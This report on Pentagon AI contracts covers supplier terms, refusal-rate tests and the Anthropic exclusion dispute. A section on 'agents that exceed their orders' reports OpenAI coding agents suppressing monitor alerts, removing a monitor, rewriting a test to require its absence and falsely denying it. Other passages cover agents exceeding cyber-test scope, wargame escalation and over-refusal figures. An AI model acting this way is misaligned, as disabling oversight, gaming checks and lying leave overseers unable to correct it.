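OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the Pentagon proposed it in an earlier draft but agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That statement covers only active contracts, so an earlier one could have contained the phrase, but OpenAI's denial covers every contract.

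OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because negotiators can easily give a draft the same number as the final version. It does not explain why a government lawyer initially confirmed the document. The signed text of one definition would probably settle the matter. Neither side had released it when The Intercept published its account on 8 September 2026, and no later resolution seems to be public. Another version, dated 27 February, has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it.

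Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. The document does not list the requests at issue or set a target refusal rate, so it is much less clear what the Pentagon meant by "minimal". Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably refers to "little or no safeguards". It could also describe a model without mistaken refusals like those that frustrated staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help choose targets for drone strikes. A military that may lawfully carry out such strikes would want a different answer, even if it also wanted safeguards against other uses.

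The clause defines the models that OpenAI was to test, evaluate and refine, so the Pentagon could have been paying for tests that find refusals and training that removes them. Refusals are easier to count than the harms they might prevent. Spending on testing therefore does not always pay for safety as a supplier such as Anthropic means it.

If OpenAI's account is right, a supplier could reject the Pentagon's wording and still keep its business. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks three weeks after the disputed February document.

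### Terms for classified networks

OpenAI defended that agreement in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quotes several of the clauses. The contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI nonetheless set three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It named four protections:

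- The models run only in the cloud, never on drones or other equipment in the field.
- OpenAI runs its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers, programs that check how people use the model. It says it keeps full discretion over this software and will not supply models without safety training.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the military use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.
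- The contract itself contains limits on use.

The contractual limits are weaker than the red lines. The contract bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not ban such weapons, so the clause mostly repeats an existing Pentagon duty. According to Lawfare's analysis, limits that refer to outside rules leave the interpretation to the Pentagon, and their enforcement depends on authorities the government controls.

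OpenAI answered part of this criticism by saying that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues instead, citing 150 years of Supreme Court decisions, that "lawful purposes" means whatever is lawful when the customer uses the product. The published text only partly supports OpenAI. It cites Directive 3000.09 by its 2023 date in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to law and policy without a date. This matters because President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September. The Intercept (2026) noted in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract. Other parts might answer the question.

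OpenAI secured a stronger limit on surveillance after first announcing its Pentagon deal. The original clause prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that agencies can lawfully buy huge amounts of personal data from brokers. Using AI to analyse all of it could amount to mass surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with commercially bought data. It also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

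Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the wording but not formally signed it. If the wording is in force, it prohibits something Jain considers lawful, even though the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy was supposed to prevent suppliers from prohibiting lawful uses. It applies only to "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so an agency that collects Americans' data while looking for something else might not breach it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* also asked what counts as mass domestic surveillance and which forms of it OpenAI thinks are currently legal.

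Tillipman (2026), a study by a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, suggests that OpenAI's control of the cloud and the safety software could constrain the Pentagon more than the explicit contract restrictions Anthropic wanted. A classifier can block a prohibited request, whereas a contract clause gives the supplier a remedy only after it learns of a breach. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement after a breach.

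Running models only in the cloud protects well against one kind of autonomous weapon, a drone that carries the model and keeps attacking after it loses contact. It protects less well against uses in which the model helps with an earlier step. Toh and Ayoub describe a successful entry in a $100 million Pentagon contest for software that directs drone swarms. The entry's lead company, Applied Intuition, planned to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for machines. Because a person gives the order, this design may be consistent with OpenAI's red line, but a translation error could still send the drones to the wrong place.

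OpenAI's "full discretion" is also hard to reconcile with the president's June memorandum, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can degrade an AI system or materially modify it without the government's approval. A classifier that blocks a new category of requests might count as degradation or as a material modification. The Pentagon could resolve this by approving changes in advance, but OpenAI would then have less discretion than it described in February. The "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract may address the issue, but the government redacted all of it.

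Engineers who work beside the troops can notice misuse that a classifier misses. The February amendments allow OpenAI's staff to work in combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings", but the company's leaders may lack the clearance to hear what those engineers have seen. In March, Mark Warner and five other Democratic senators raised this problem in letters to OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI (Senator Warner's office, 2026). They asked whether cleared employees had any way to alert uncleared executives, and what testing, auditing and monitoring the companies ensured through contracts or technical means.

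OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one, including Anthropic's. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputed this in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, writing that Claude Gov also came with classifiers that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor queries. In August the court found that Claude Gov's monitor cannot block anything, which supports OpenAI on the classifiers. But Anthropic had an explicit prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare that did not depend on the Pentagon's own policy. OpenAI gave up some clarity in the contract and says it got more technical control in return.

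Google seems to have accepted less of both. Its April 2026 agreement allows any lawful government purpose. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*, the contract adds that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight and control. "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the contract allows both uses with appropriate oversight. Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions. It also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which credits The Information. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

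OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms as OpenAI. Google's deal suggests that either the Pentagon did not do so or Google accepted weaker terms.

On 1 May, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, for "lawful operational use". Little is public about the other six companies' terms.

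| Supplier | Permitted use | Known limits | Who controls the safety settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Deliberate surveillance of Americans; autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control; some other high-stakes decisions | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight | Google, but it reportedly adjusts them on request |
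| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Lawful operational use | Apparently not public | Apparently not public |
| NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle | Lawful operational use | Apparently not public | Apparently not public |

Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a 6 July letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon had given lawmakers no details beyond the phrase about lawful use. Warren (2026) asked for the full text of all eight agreements and the reasons for any differences between them. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. A buyer can examine an unreleased model privately, but outsiders had no public record of Reflection's performance or safety to check.

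Warren also noticed that the Pentagon measured its progress by volume of use. The Pentagon announced in May that more than 1.3 million staff had written tens of millions of prompts and set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents in five months. These numbers show that people use the tools, but they don't measure whether the answers are right.

### Can the Pentagon check what it buys?

A safety clause has little effect if the customer cannot tell whether the supplier has met it. Tillipman considers this a bigger problem than the dispute over permitted uses. She argues that the government has not secured enough transparency, audit rights or safeguards because it buys AI through commercial procedures not designed for such complex technology. Toh and Ayoub also doubt that the Pentagon always has the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems.

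Testing takes a lot of work even with full access. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials, which a computer can run and mark if each question has a known answer. If an analyst has to spend five minutes judging each response, the trials take 2,500 hours, or about four weeks for 16 people, for just one task and one version of a model. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. Testers could run far fewer trials for low-risk work, but they would need many more people, or much better automated tests, to test several dangerous uses to this standard at once.

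The Pentagon has instead reduced its independent testing staff. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink by roughly half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He called many of its functions redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services run most operational tests, while this office oversees their plans and reports the results to Congress. The cut therefore may not reduce the number of tests much, but it leaves fewer people to notice when a service has tested its own system too leniently. Toh and Ayoub write that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" department-wide efforts to test major weapons and to assess risks to civilians.

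Hegseth's case for the cut would be stronger if the money had moved to AI testing elsewhere in the department, but public budgets make this hard to check. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in 2026, but that figure includes drones and other hardware and excludes AI inside many other systems. The Pentagon also plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029 and $8.9 billion on drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft from 2025 to 2029. Toh and Ayoub, who collected these figures, group the spending by what the systems do and don't list testing separately. Some intelligence spending is also secret.

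A large budget alone does not produce a working system. The Army's partnership with Microsoft on its headset never produced an effective prototype, and GAO's auditors found vague requirements at Maven. More testers would not have helped much in either case until somebody decided what the product had to achieve.

The Pentagon can also hire outside companies to help with testing. Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, announced in February 2024 that the Pentagon's AI office had chosen it to develop a framework for testing large language models. Scale has the right expertise, but it also sells AI to the military, and in 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit picked it to build AI agents for military planning. A testing company that also sells AI has a reason to avoid standards that its own products would fail. The Pentagon could reduce this conflict by barring companies from testing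 the kinds of systems they sell, though this would leave fewer qualified testers.

The Pentagon relies partly on the expertise of the suppliers it is supposed to check. Under the 2025 agreements, these companies forecast risks, comment on strategy and train staff. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also plans a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and its own officials to discuss new capabilities and privacy. These arrangements help officials who know less about the technology than the companies do, but also make it harder for them to recognise self-serving answers.

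### What contractors ask of their own suppliers

Palantir and Anduril buy models, cloud services and parts from other companies, so they could demand evidence of safety before the Pentagon sees a product. Defence rules already require contractors to pass cybersecurity requirements down to subcontractors that handle certain sensitive information. There is little public evidence on whether contractors make similar demands for reliability and alignment training, because companies rarely publish their supplier agreements.

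In the best-documented case, the supplier set limits for the contractor. Palantir and the Pentagon's other platform partners accepted Anthropic's usage policy. Palantir may also have asked Anthropic for test results or notice of faults, but the court's account of Claude Gov's testing is mostly about cloud providers and the Pentagon.

A prime contractor has good commercial reasons to ask model developers for safety work. Palantir won an Army contract in 2025 worth up to $10 billion, and an embarrassing model failure in Maven could put future sales at risk. Palantir can also switch to another developer's model more easily than the Pentagon can replace Maven. But a contractor has much the same measurement problem as its customer, and it may not want to record a weakness it would then have to disclose.

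The June memorandum's threat to end contracts extends to subcontractors, which gives contractors a more definite reason to ask about control. A contractor that builds a model into its platform will therefore want a promise that the developer cannot switch off or restrict the model without approval. The developer can make that promise in one clause, but producing evidence that the model rarely makes dangerous mistakes takes months.

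Industry leaders also help decide what counts as enough evidence. Toh and Ayoub report that these leaders have gained influence over how the Pentagon buys, tests and oversees technologies in which they have a financial stake. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy for weakening the West's ability to deter China. He may be right that some reviews needlessly delay useful tools, but his company would also save money if the Pentagon required fewer reviews.

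## Does safety training get in the way of military tasks?

Safety training gets in the way when a commercial model declines a soldier's question about violence, weapons or terrorism. These are ordinary subjects in an armed force, but developers train their models to treat them with caution. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, recalled wondering what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight and left American troops at risk. He has also argued that the policy preferences in Claude could leave troops with ineffective equipment, according to Quartz's *Claude would 'pollute' the Pentagon’s supply chain, a top official says*.

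Michael made these arguments during a dispute with Anthropic, but tests suggest the problem he describes is real. It is less clear how much of safety training has this problem, because a model that ignores its instructions or misjudges a crisis is also bad at military work.

### How often models refuse soldiers' questions

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 military questions to 31 public models and three military ones. US Army veterans wrote the questions without AI help, and the main author had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. They looked for questions that troops would realistically and often ask, and that current models were likely to refuse.

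A program searched each response for phrases such as "I can't". When it found one, a second language model judged whether the response was a refusal, a deflection (a vague reply or a change of subject) or an admission that the model lacked the information. Blank responses went into a separate category, because they probably came from filters outside the model that a supplier could easily remove.

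The results varied enormously. Refusal rates reached 98.2 percent, and deflection rates ran from zero to 21.3 percent. These are some of the scores, as percentages of responses:

| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused | Blank or lacked information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 25.8 | 1.4 |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7 | 2.1 | 33.8 | 0.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 33.5 | 13.4 |
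| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 45.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 1.2 | 60.3 | 0.5 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 69.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0 | 0.3 | 96.7 | 0.0 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 0.0 | 98.2 | 0.0 |

A supplier's contract terms are a poor guide to how its models behave. Anthropic rejected the "any lawful use" term and OpenAI accepted a version of it, yet the commercial Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about 11 times as many of these questions as GPT-5.2. OpenAI's commercial models were among the most likely to refuse, which may help explain why the Pentagon proposed "minimal refusal rates" to the company.

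Training a model on military material did not necessarily make it refuse less often. EdgeRunner 20B, a military version of a public OpenAI model, refused almost exactly as often as the original. EdgeRunner Medium, based on a model from the French company Mistral, answered most of the questions.

FitzGerald and colleagues all work at EdgeRunner AI, which makes the three military models. The company stands to benefit from their conclusion that armed forces need models designed for military use from the ground up. In their favour, they published a very low score for one of their own products. But they have kept the veterans' questions private, so most outsiders can't check whether every question was as legitimate as they say. American service members and civil servants can ask to audit the data.

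The veterans selected questions that models were likely to refuse, so the headline scores do not measure how often a model refuses in a normal day's work. If 2 percent of a headquarters' prompts resembled these questions, a model that refused 95 percent of those and nothing else would refuse 19 prompts in every 1,000. Those refusals may be a minor nuisance during planning but a serious danger under fire.

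Whether a model answers also depends a good deal on wording. FitzGerald and colleagues had three language models write variations on the veterans' questions, and all 34 models tested answered more of the variations than of the originals. GPT-5.2's answer rate rose from 4.2 to 15.9 percent, and Cohere's Command R+ rose from 17.5 to 69.3 percent.

The test's scoring checked whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct. A vague reply would have counted as an answer if it contained none of the listed phrases. This matters because a soldier who sees a refusal can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but may act on a confident wrong answer without noticing the mistake.

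FitzGerald and colleagues also removed many of EdgeRunner 20B's refusals, which greatly raised its answer rate but slightly lowered its average performance on other tasks.

### Versions for government customers

Developers mostly deal with the problem by supplying a different version of the model. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information". The company said it had used feedback from government customers to build the models and had put them through the same safety testing as its other models. It also listed a better understanding of intelligence documents and stronger skills in important languages as improvements.

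Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon, goes a little further. It says Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests that the company would prohibit for civilians, such as those involving military operations and threat analysis. Anthropic had good reason to stress this in a case about whether its product was fit for military use. Neither document gives a refusal rate, and FitzGerald and colleagues tested only the commercial versions of Claude.

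In 2025, Claude refused prompts from disease experts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had the wrong version of the model. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited these refusals in the lawsuit, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency thought the limits were malicious or careless, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic dealt with them.

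The repair took time. Anthropic says it acted promptly, but an email from its contract talks with the Pentagon, which ran from December 2025, described the problem as "almost resolved". A delay of days or weeks is tolerable in most office work but would be much worse in a military operation. On a classified network, a fix would also mean supplying a new model. The Pentagon therefore has to find unwanted refusals before it puts a model into service.

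Testers cannot find every refusal by asking each question once. As Anthropic's complaint explains, a language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A model that answers a question in an exercise may occasionally refuse it in wartime. Testers would have to repeat important questions many times and in different wordings.

Other developers have made similar concessions. OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to lift all guardrails for government users on unclassified systems, according to the trade publication Built In. "Guardrails" could mean contract terms, filters outside the model or trained refusals, and suppliers can drop the first two without retraining the model. OpenAI has since said that it will not supply the Pentagon with models that lack safety training, so "all" may be an exaggeration.

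### Agents that exceed their orders

Soldiers notice refusals more than any other part of alignment training. The same training is also supposed to make a model respect the limits of a task, which an armed force needs as much as any other customer does. Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026, both involving AI agents doing routine programming for the company's staff, show what can go wrong.

In the first incident, on 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to collect employee feedback from the chat application Slack, and told it not to post anything there while searching. While the agent was working, a monitor that watches for AI misbehaviour stalled. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, gives the fullest account of what followed. The agent at first treated automatic safety alerts as exempt from the rule against posting,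 and a second agent working under it warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its position and ordered the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them any more.

OpenAI discovered the second incident on 6 October. A user had asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version, and another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When the Astra agent passed the job to a subordinate agent, it loosened that instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. The agents then removed the monitor and replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked the Astra agent whether it had removed the monitor, it falsely said no.

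OpenAI did not give either incident its highest severity rating, and neither run stopped automatically. The company has also seen agents launch new software with monitoring switched off in several other cases. It suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning too much determination to finish the job, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI has since told its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans to shut down any type of work that lacks an adequate safety case.

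Nobody has reported a military agent doing this. But an agent in a headquarters could easily make the same mistake, for example by treating an order to keep radio silence as permission to switch off its own fault warnings. For a commander, the false denial would be worse than the mistake, because he or she would go on relying on a safeguard that no longer existed. No armed force would benefit from such behaviour, whatever its view of refusals.

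METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists other cases of overreach in its public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. At one count, 25 of its cases combined overreach with deception, but in none had an agent effectively disabled its monitors. OpenAI's October incidents therefore look like a new kind of failure, at least among published cases.

Cyber operations offer a closer parallel to military work. During a test that the UK AI Security Institute began on 25 July 2026, models from two developers went beyond their assigned scope. OpenAI says 19 events were found, two of them involving its GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute later reported that in its July testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute ran that test with the model's cyber safeguards off, which is roughly what a military customer might ask for. A cyber unit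 wants a model that will attack its target, but one that also attacks bystanders could start a diplomatic crisis.

Some safety training also improves performance. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. When it trained a model to remember them better, the model also stayed within its limits for longer. An army that uses an agent to plan a week of supply convoys would want this training for both safety and performance.

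### Models in simulated crises

A military might also use a language model to advise commanders, as the Pentagon already does to some extent through Maven. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how such advice might turn out by having the same model play the leaders of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some occasionally used nuclear weapons.

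The base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, was the most dangerous model in the experiment. This is some of the best evidence that safety training can improve military judgement. It isn't conclusive, because the base model was also worse at following instructions in general, and the experiment could not separate that effect from the effect of safety training.

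Newer models still escalate in wargames. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, describes 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. No model chose to give way or withdraw, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

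GPT-5.2 also refused 95 percent of the veterans' questions. A model can evidently refuse to tell a soldier about a weapon and still play a reckless commander, so its refusal rate is a poor measure of its judgement. Payne's models may have treated the crisis as a game to win, and he did not have people play the same games for comparison.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The people and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed considerably with the details of the scenario. An adviser that is usually right but sometimes unusually aggressive is hard to supervise, because its usual good advice encourages people to trust it.

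Other researchers have asked whether models follow the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians and civilian property. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall ran 90 crisis simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and recorded the targets each model chose. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as a crisis went on.

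Drinkall did not test Claude, and the models he tested are now old, but his results fit Anthropic's claim that its model was not ready for autonomous weapons. They also matter for the "any lawful use" term, because even if a government promises to use a model only for lawful purposes, the model may still propose unlawful targets that someone has to catch.

Models are better at refusing unlawful requests when the illegality is obvious. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Gaitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models requests that plainly violated the laws of war, and most of the models refused. They were more likely to comply when a request used technical language or asked for computer code. Adding a standard safety instruction made the models explain their refusals better, which would help a soldier tell a legal objection from a mistake.

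### Does a model that refuses less change in other ways?

A military customer would like to remove unwanted refusals and leave everything else as it was, but there is little direct evidence on whether this is possible. The modified model that FitzGerald and colleagues produced lost about 2 percent on average across military and general tasks. But its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, fell by 13 percent, and an intelligence analyst would care about that loss. FitzGerald and colleagues studied one small model in detail, and a developer that retrained a large model carefully might do better.

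In a more reassuring experiment, training a model to refuse less did not by itself make its answers hostile to people in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave people. For comparison, they trained another copy to comply with harmful requests, and it refused much less but seldom gave disturbing answers to the unrelated questions.

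The effect of the flawed code also largely vanished when the training examples included a legitimate reason for it, such as a class on computer security. This suggests that military training examples might do less damage if they present an attack as a lawful order within clear limits than if they simply reward compliance. Nobody seems to have published a test of this with military data.

Developers have both the commercial and government versions of their models, so they could run a more direct test by giving both versions the same lawful questions, unlawful orders, long tasks with strict limits, and simulated crises. If the government version differed only on the lawful questions, the Pentagon could remove refusals with more confidence. No developer appears to have published such a comparison, and the crisis and laws-of-war experiments all used ordinary models.

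### Which safety work conflicts with military performance

Safety training most clearly conflicts with military tasks when a model refuses lawful military questions. These refusals waste time and sometimes put people in danger, so customers see removing them as fixing a fault. FitzGerald and colleagues want closed military models to reach "zero refusals", though they would keep safety behaviours that don't interfere with a mission.

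Zero refusals is probably the wrong target, even for an armed force. Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and a commander who wants to avoid war crimes has reason to want a model that objects to such orders too. The veterans' questions were all meant to be legitimate, so the scores don't measure whether a model that answers them all would also help with a massacre. A better measure would count mistaken refusals and mistaken compliance separately. Reducing one may increase the other, and a customer that measures only refusals would miss a rise in mistaken compliance.

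Safety work supports military performance when it helps a model remember its instructions, stay within the scope of its task and report honestly on what it has done. The October incidents involved failures of all these kinds, and an armed force would have been at least as unhappy with them as OpenAI was. Work on steadier judgement in a crisis would also support military performance, although no developer has shown that it can reliably produce such judgement.

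Whether the military wants software that monitors AI agents will depend largely on who can switch it off. OpenAI has built a monitor that can pause an agent and alert its user when the agent seems to be crossing a limit. A commander who controls such a monitor can stop a runaway agent. If the supplier controls it, even identical software could interrupt an operation by pausing the agent, which is what Michael feared.

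## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

The Pentagon and Anthropic argued for months over two restrictions in a usage policy before the Pentagon excluded the company in March 2026. The official case for the exclusion included Michael's fear that a supplier could interrupt an operation. Two court cases followed, with opposite results. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public statements. A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second exclusion, which Defense Secretary Hegseth had ordered in March under a different law.

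### From negotiation to ultimatum

The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave a detailed history in its August ruling, and the government disputed little of it. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Some months later, Hegseth's January memorandum made a similar term standard.

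Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had accepted both for about two years, during which its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a top-secret facility clearance. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was mostly about who would have final authority over Claude's use, rather than about a planned operation.

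Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract wording from 4 December. On 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The two sides were less polite in public. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against democracies' abuse of AI.

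Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave an account of the meeting that the government did not contest. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but he said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term, and threatened it with one of two consequences if it refused:

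- He could designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency.
- He could invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, and compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

The second threat implied that the military needed Claude, even though the first had treated it as too dangerous to use. The two threats are not completely contradictory, since a military that depends heavily on a product has more to fear from a supplier it distrusts. But a buyer that really suspected sabotage would be unlikely to want to force the supplier to keep providing the product.

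Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out.

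A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Taken literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering its customers' emails.

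The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day under two laws, passed in 2010 and 2018. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

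### Who should set the limits?

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, summarised the disagreement neutrally in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. She wrote that Anthropic considered Claude unready for safe use in two areas, while the Pentagon said that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

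The Pentagon's best argument is that voters and Congress can hold a president accountable but have little influence over a company's usage policy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can pass a law or withhold money. Even a short list of prohibited uses needs somebody to interpret it. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Anthropic seems to have meant this as a concession, but it would be useless to a crew with seconds to stop a missile. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in operational decisions.

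Joel Thayer makes a more moderate version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He works at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, and filed a brief supporting the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical AI taking the business while reserving control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what capabilities they have.

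The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic could alter the product. In his memo, Michael described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that the company might disable it or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic could not do either, because it has no access to the model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government later dropped this claim and made a better argument, that Anthropic trains every new version and could quietly build its own moral and policy judgements into the next.

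Testing would not completely remove this risk. If a new version wrongly refused one relevant prompt in 10,000, a test with 3,000 prompts would have about a 74 percent chance of missing the problem. Any developer could also train a model to refuse only in circumstances that testers were unlikely to try. The government conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and said the difference was whether it trusted the developer.

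A buyer that cannot fully inspect a product has good reason to care whether it can trust the seller. Anthropic had said openly that it did not want Claude to do certain lawful things, and a cautious official might wonder whether the company would sabotage the product to prevent them. Its behaviour suggested otherwise, since a company planning sabotage would not normally announce its objections, negotiate over them for months and offer to help its customer leave.

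Anthropic defended its two restrictions on different grounds. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon could test that claim, and a better model might eventually make the restriction unnecessary. But Anthropic's contract would have left Anthropic to decide when a model was reliable enough.

Anthropic's main argument against mass surveillance was that the law had not caught up with AI. For example, an analyst may lawfully read purchased location records but has time for only a limited number, whereas a model could go through millions. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is another reliability concern.

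Congress is the obvious body to update the law, so the Pentagon could fairly ask why a company should do so first. Anthropic answered that it did not have to take part in the meantime. Both positions are reasonable, and they are compatible if the Pentagon buys from another company. The courts had to decide whether the government could do more than switch suppliers.

### The district court's ruling

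Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March because the two laws provide for different kinds of review. A company excluded under the 2018 law can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of being notified (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Lin heard the challenges to the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. She suspended all three on 26 March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on almost everything.

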